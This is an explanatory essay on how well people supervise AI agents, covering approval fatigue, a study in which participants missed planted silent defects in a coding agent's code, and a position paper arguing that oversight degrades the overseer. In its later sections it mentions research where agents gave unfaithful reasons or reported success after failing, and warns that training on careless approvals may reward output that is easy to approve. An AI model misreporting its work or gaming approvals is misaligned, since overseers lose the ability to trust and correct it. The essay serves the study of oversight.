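Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and it takes 30 seconds to read a request properly. Over ten days, the user would spend more than eight hours reading to find one harmful request. Unless the harm would be worse than losing a day's work, the user is better off approving everything. If the agent asked only about the riskiest 5 percent of actions, and these included the harmful one, the user could find it with 25 minutes of reading.

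In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported how people used its coding agent. New users let the agent take every action without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

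Anthropic interpreted this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who approve each action can refuse one without interrupting. Once they stop approving each action, interruptions would probably increase even if they watched no more closely than before. The data also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

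### Faulty code that passes its checks

To test whether people catch a coding agent's mistakes, Dissanayake and colleagues planted some in its code. They asked 36 people who knew some Python, a programming language, to complete six short tasks with the agent. Each task required a single function in software for managing things like gym classes and bills. The agent's edits went straight into the file, and participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

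Before handing in a task, participants had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality. Each participant did two tasks of each kind below, in one of several orders.

| Kind of task | The agent's code | The automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Passed |
| Silent defect | Wrong in a less obvious way | Passed |
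| Visible failure | Wrong | Failed, with a comment that exposed the problem |

One silent defect made the code for a billing task ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could discover this by entering a charge and a refund of the same amount, which should have left a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In the other 43 cases they handed in faulty code, and in 34 of those (79 percent) they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying faulty code.

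Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop-off came before the second stage, where participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but participants did not realise what it meant.

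Beginner programmers resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. These results fit Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs skill in the underlying work, and offer no evidence that practice in delegating can replace it.

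People who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged oversight by how much of the time people spent typing could therefore rate those who missed defects above those who found them. The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart rate with a watch, but neither measure reliably distinguished people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

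Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they caught.

### After a visible failure

Several people in the interviews said that an obvious mistake had made them more careful. The experiment tested how long this lasts. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task.

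The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues called the result suggestive. The two groups also did mostly different tasks, and the success rate on silent defects ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task.

The result is still odd if the extra caution simply wore off. Participants who had not yet had a visible failure in that round resolved about 39 percent of the silent defects, so the second group should have resolved about four of 11. Perhaps the correct task reassured them too much, but one or two unusually careless people could also have produced a result this low. Across both groups, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one.

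Feedback may have had a longer-lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were wrong, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They had also had more practice by then, so the increase can't be attributed to feedback alone.

The study differs from ordinary work in ways that could make people either more or less likely to catch defects. Four of every six tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a good agent would. But nothing depended on the results, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. The tasks were also short. Programmers on a large project would have far more code to check, but they would also have colleagues and better tests. Because no group reviewed code written by people, the study shows that people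 miss an agent's silent defects, but not whether they would catch more of a colleague's.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision requires.

They begin with the phrase "human in the loop", which they think now combines three traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the system. The user of an AI agent may do all three jobs by clicking one "approve" button, while also trying to get their own work done. The three traditions explain what people now expect of the user better than they explain the phrase's origin, since the first "human in the loop"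 that Anderson and Fort found in print was a naval target-tracker who did none of these jobs.

The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than a person can review them.
2. The person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.
3. Because the agent does the work, the person gets less practice at it and becomes worse at judging it.
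4. Developers use approvals to evaluate agents and to train them further.
5. Training on careless approvals rewards agents for output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries, and this makes careful review even less likely.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and accepted passing tests as proof. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* took similar shortcuts. For the third step, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into older automation and on studies of people who use AI for other work. One of these studies found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not measure whether they could supervise an agent.

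The last two steps are an inference. Mitchell and colleagues present the full cycle as a possibility, and they don't report a case in which tired approvers made an agent harder to supervise. But developers do train models on people's ratings, and other research has found that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily.

Their slogan also combines two causes. People who delegate a task stop practising it, whether or not they check the result. Careful checking gives back some of that practice, since a programmer who works out why a refund is missing from a total is still reasoning about code. Delegation may wear down skill, while long hours of repetitive approval may wear down attention. If so, an employer would need to treat them separately, with unassisted work to maintain skill and fewer requests or more breaks to maintain attention. To test the claim, researchers would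 have to spend months following people who supervise agents and compare them with others who do the same work unaided.

### Objections and remedies

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The finding that experienced users of agents caught no more defects than less experienced ones gives this reply some support, though it comes from comparing different people at one time, not from following the same people as they learned.

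Others think better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but add that explanations can increase unwarranted trust and that no interface can help someone who has been approving requests all day or doesn't understand the work. The coding experiment suggests that much depends on the tool. The automatic checks exposed every visible failure, but some participants took a passed check as proof that the code was right.

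The third objection is that developers will align agents so well with people's wishes that the agents won't need close oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that laws require oversight now. They also argue that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail someone. These replies don't rule out the weaker objection that better agents need less supervision. But better agents would also fail less often, and supervisors who seldom see a failure have little reason to keep watching for one.

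Several of their remedies concern how people approve an agent's work. Users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking about each one. Employers could assign oversight of an agent to people who don't benefit when its work is approved.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor notices, and arranging a break or retraining for someone who misses them. Bainbridge had worried that artificial failures would make operators distrust a system, but Mitchell and colleagues worry that an employer could use the records to judge workers' performance. They concede that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much.

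### Where the comparison with older automation breaks down

A pilot supervising an autopilot reads a small set of instruments, each in less than a second, while the supervisor of a coding agent has to read text. Senders's method for calculating how often to look at an instrument doesn't apply to code, because it assumes there is a limit to how fast a signal can change. If an altimeter reads correctly now, it will probably be close to correct a second from now. A correct line of code is little evidence that the next line is correct, so someone who checks every tenth line can easily miss a fault in the other nine.

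Much of what the supervisor reads also comes from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or reported success after failing. Older automation had a milder form of this problem. At Three Mile Island, for example, a light showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position. An agent's summary can mislead in the same way if it describes what the agent attempted, so a supervisor needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as a log of the commands that ran.

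Failures are harder to see when there is no target to compare the result with. A pilot can compare the displayed altitude with the one they selected, but a user's request is rarely that exact. For example, the user may not have thought about refunds until the total comes out wrong.

In another respect the agent's supervisor has an easier job, because faulty code stays in the file. The supervisor can come back to it later, write a test that will catch the same mistake every time, or ask a colleague to look. Mackworth's subjects, by contrast, had about a second to notice a double jump of the pointer, and a driver may have only a few seconds to take over. Research on the vigilance decrement and on takeover time therefore applies mainly to agents that act while the user watches, whereas research on how people check a computer's recommendations applies to finished work of any kind.

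This advantage lasts only as long as someone can undo the mistake. Programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files, but an agent may also send an email, transfer money or make private data public. Anthropic's February data included a large sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Anthropic's own model classified only 0.8 percent of these actions as irreversible, but an agent can take 1,000 actions in a short time, and at that rate eight of them would be irreversible. Requests for approval would help most before irreversible actions, provided the software can recognise them in advance.

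Stopping an agent isn't always safe either. If the user interrupts it while it is moving records from one database to another, some records may end up in both or in neither. Even when a change is easy to reverse, its consequences may not be. A programmer who finds the refund error after a month can correct the code in a minute, but customers will already have received the wrong bills.
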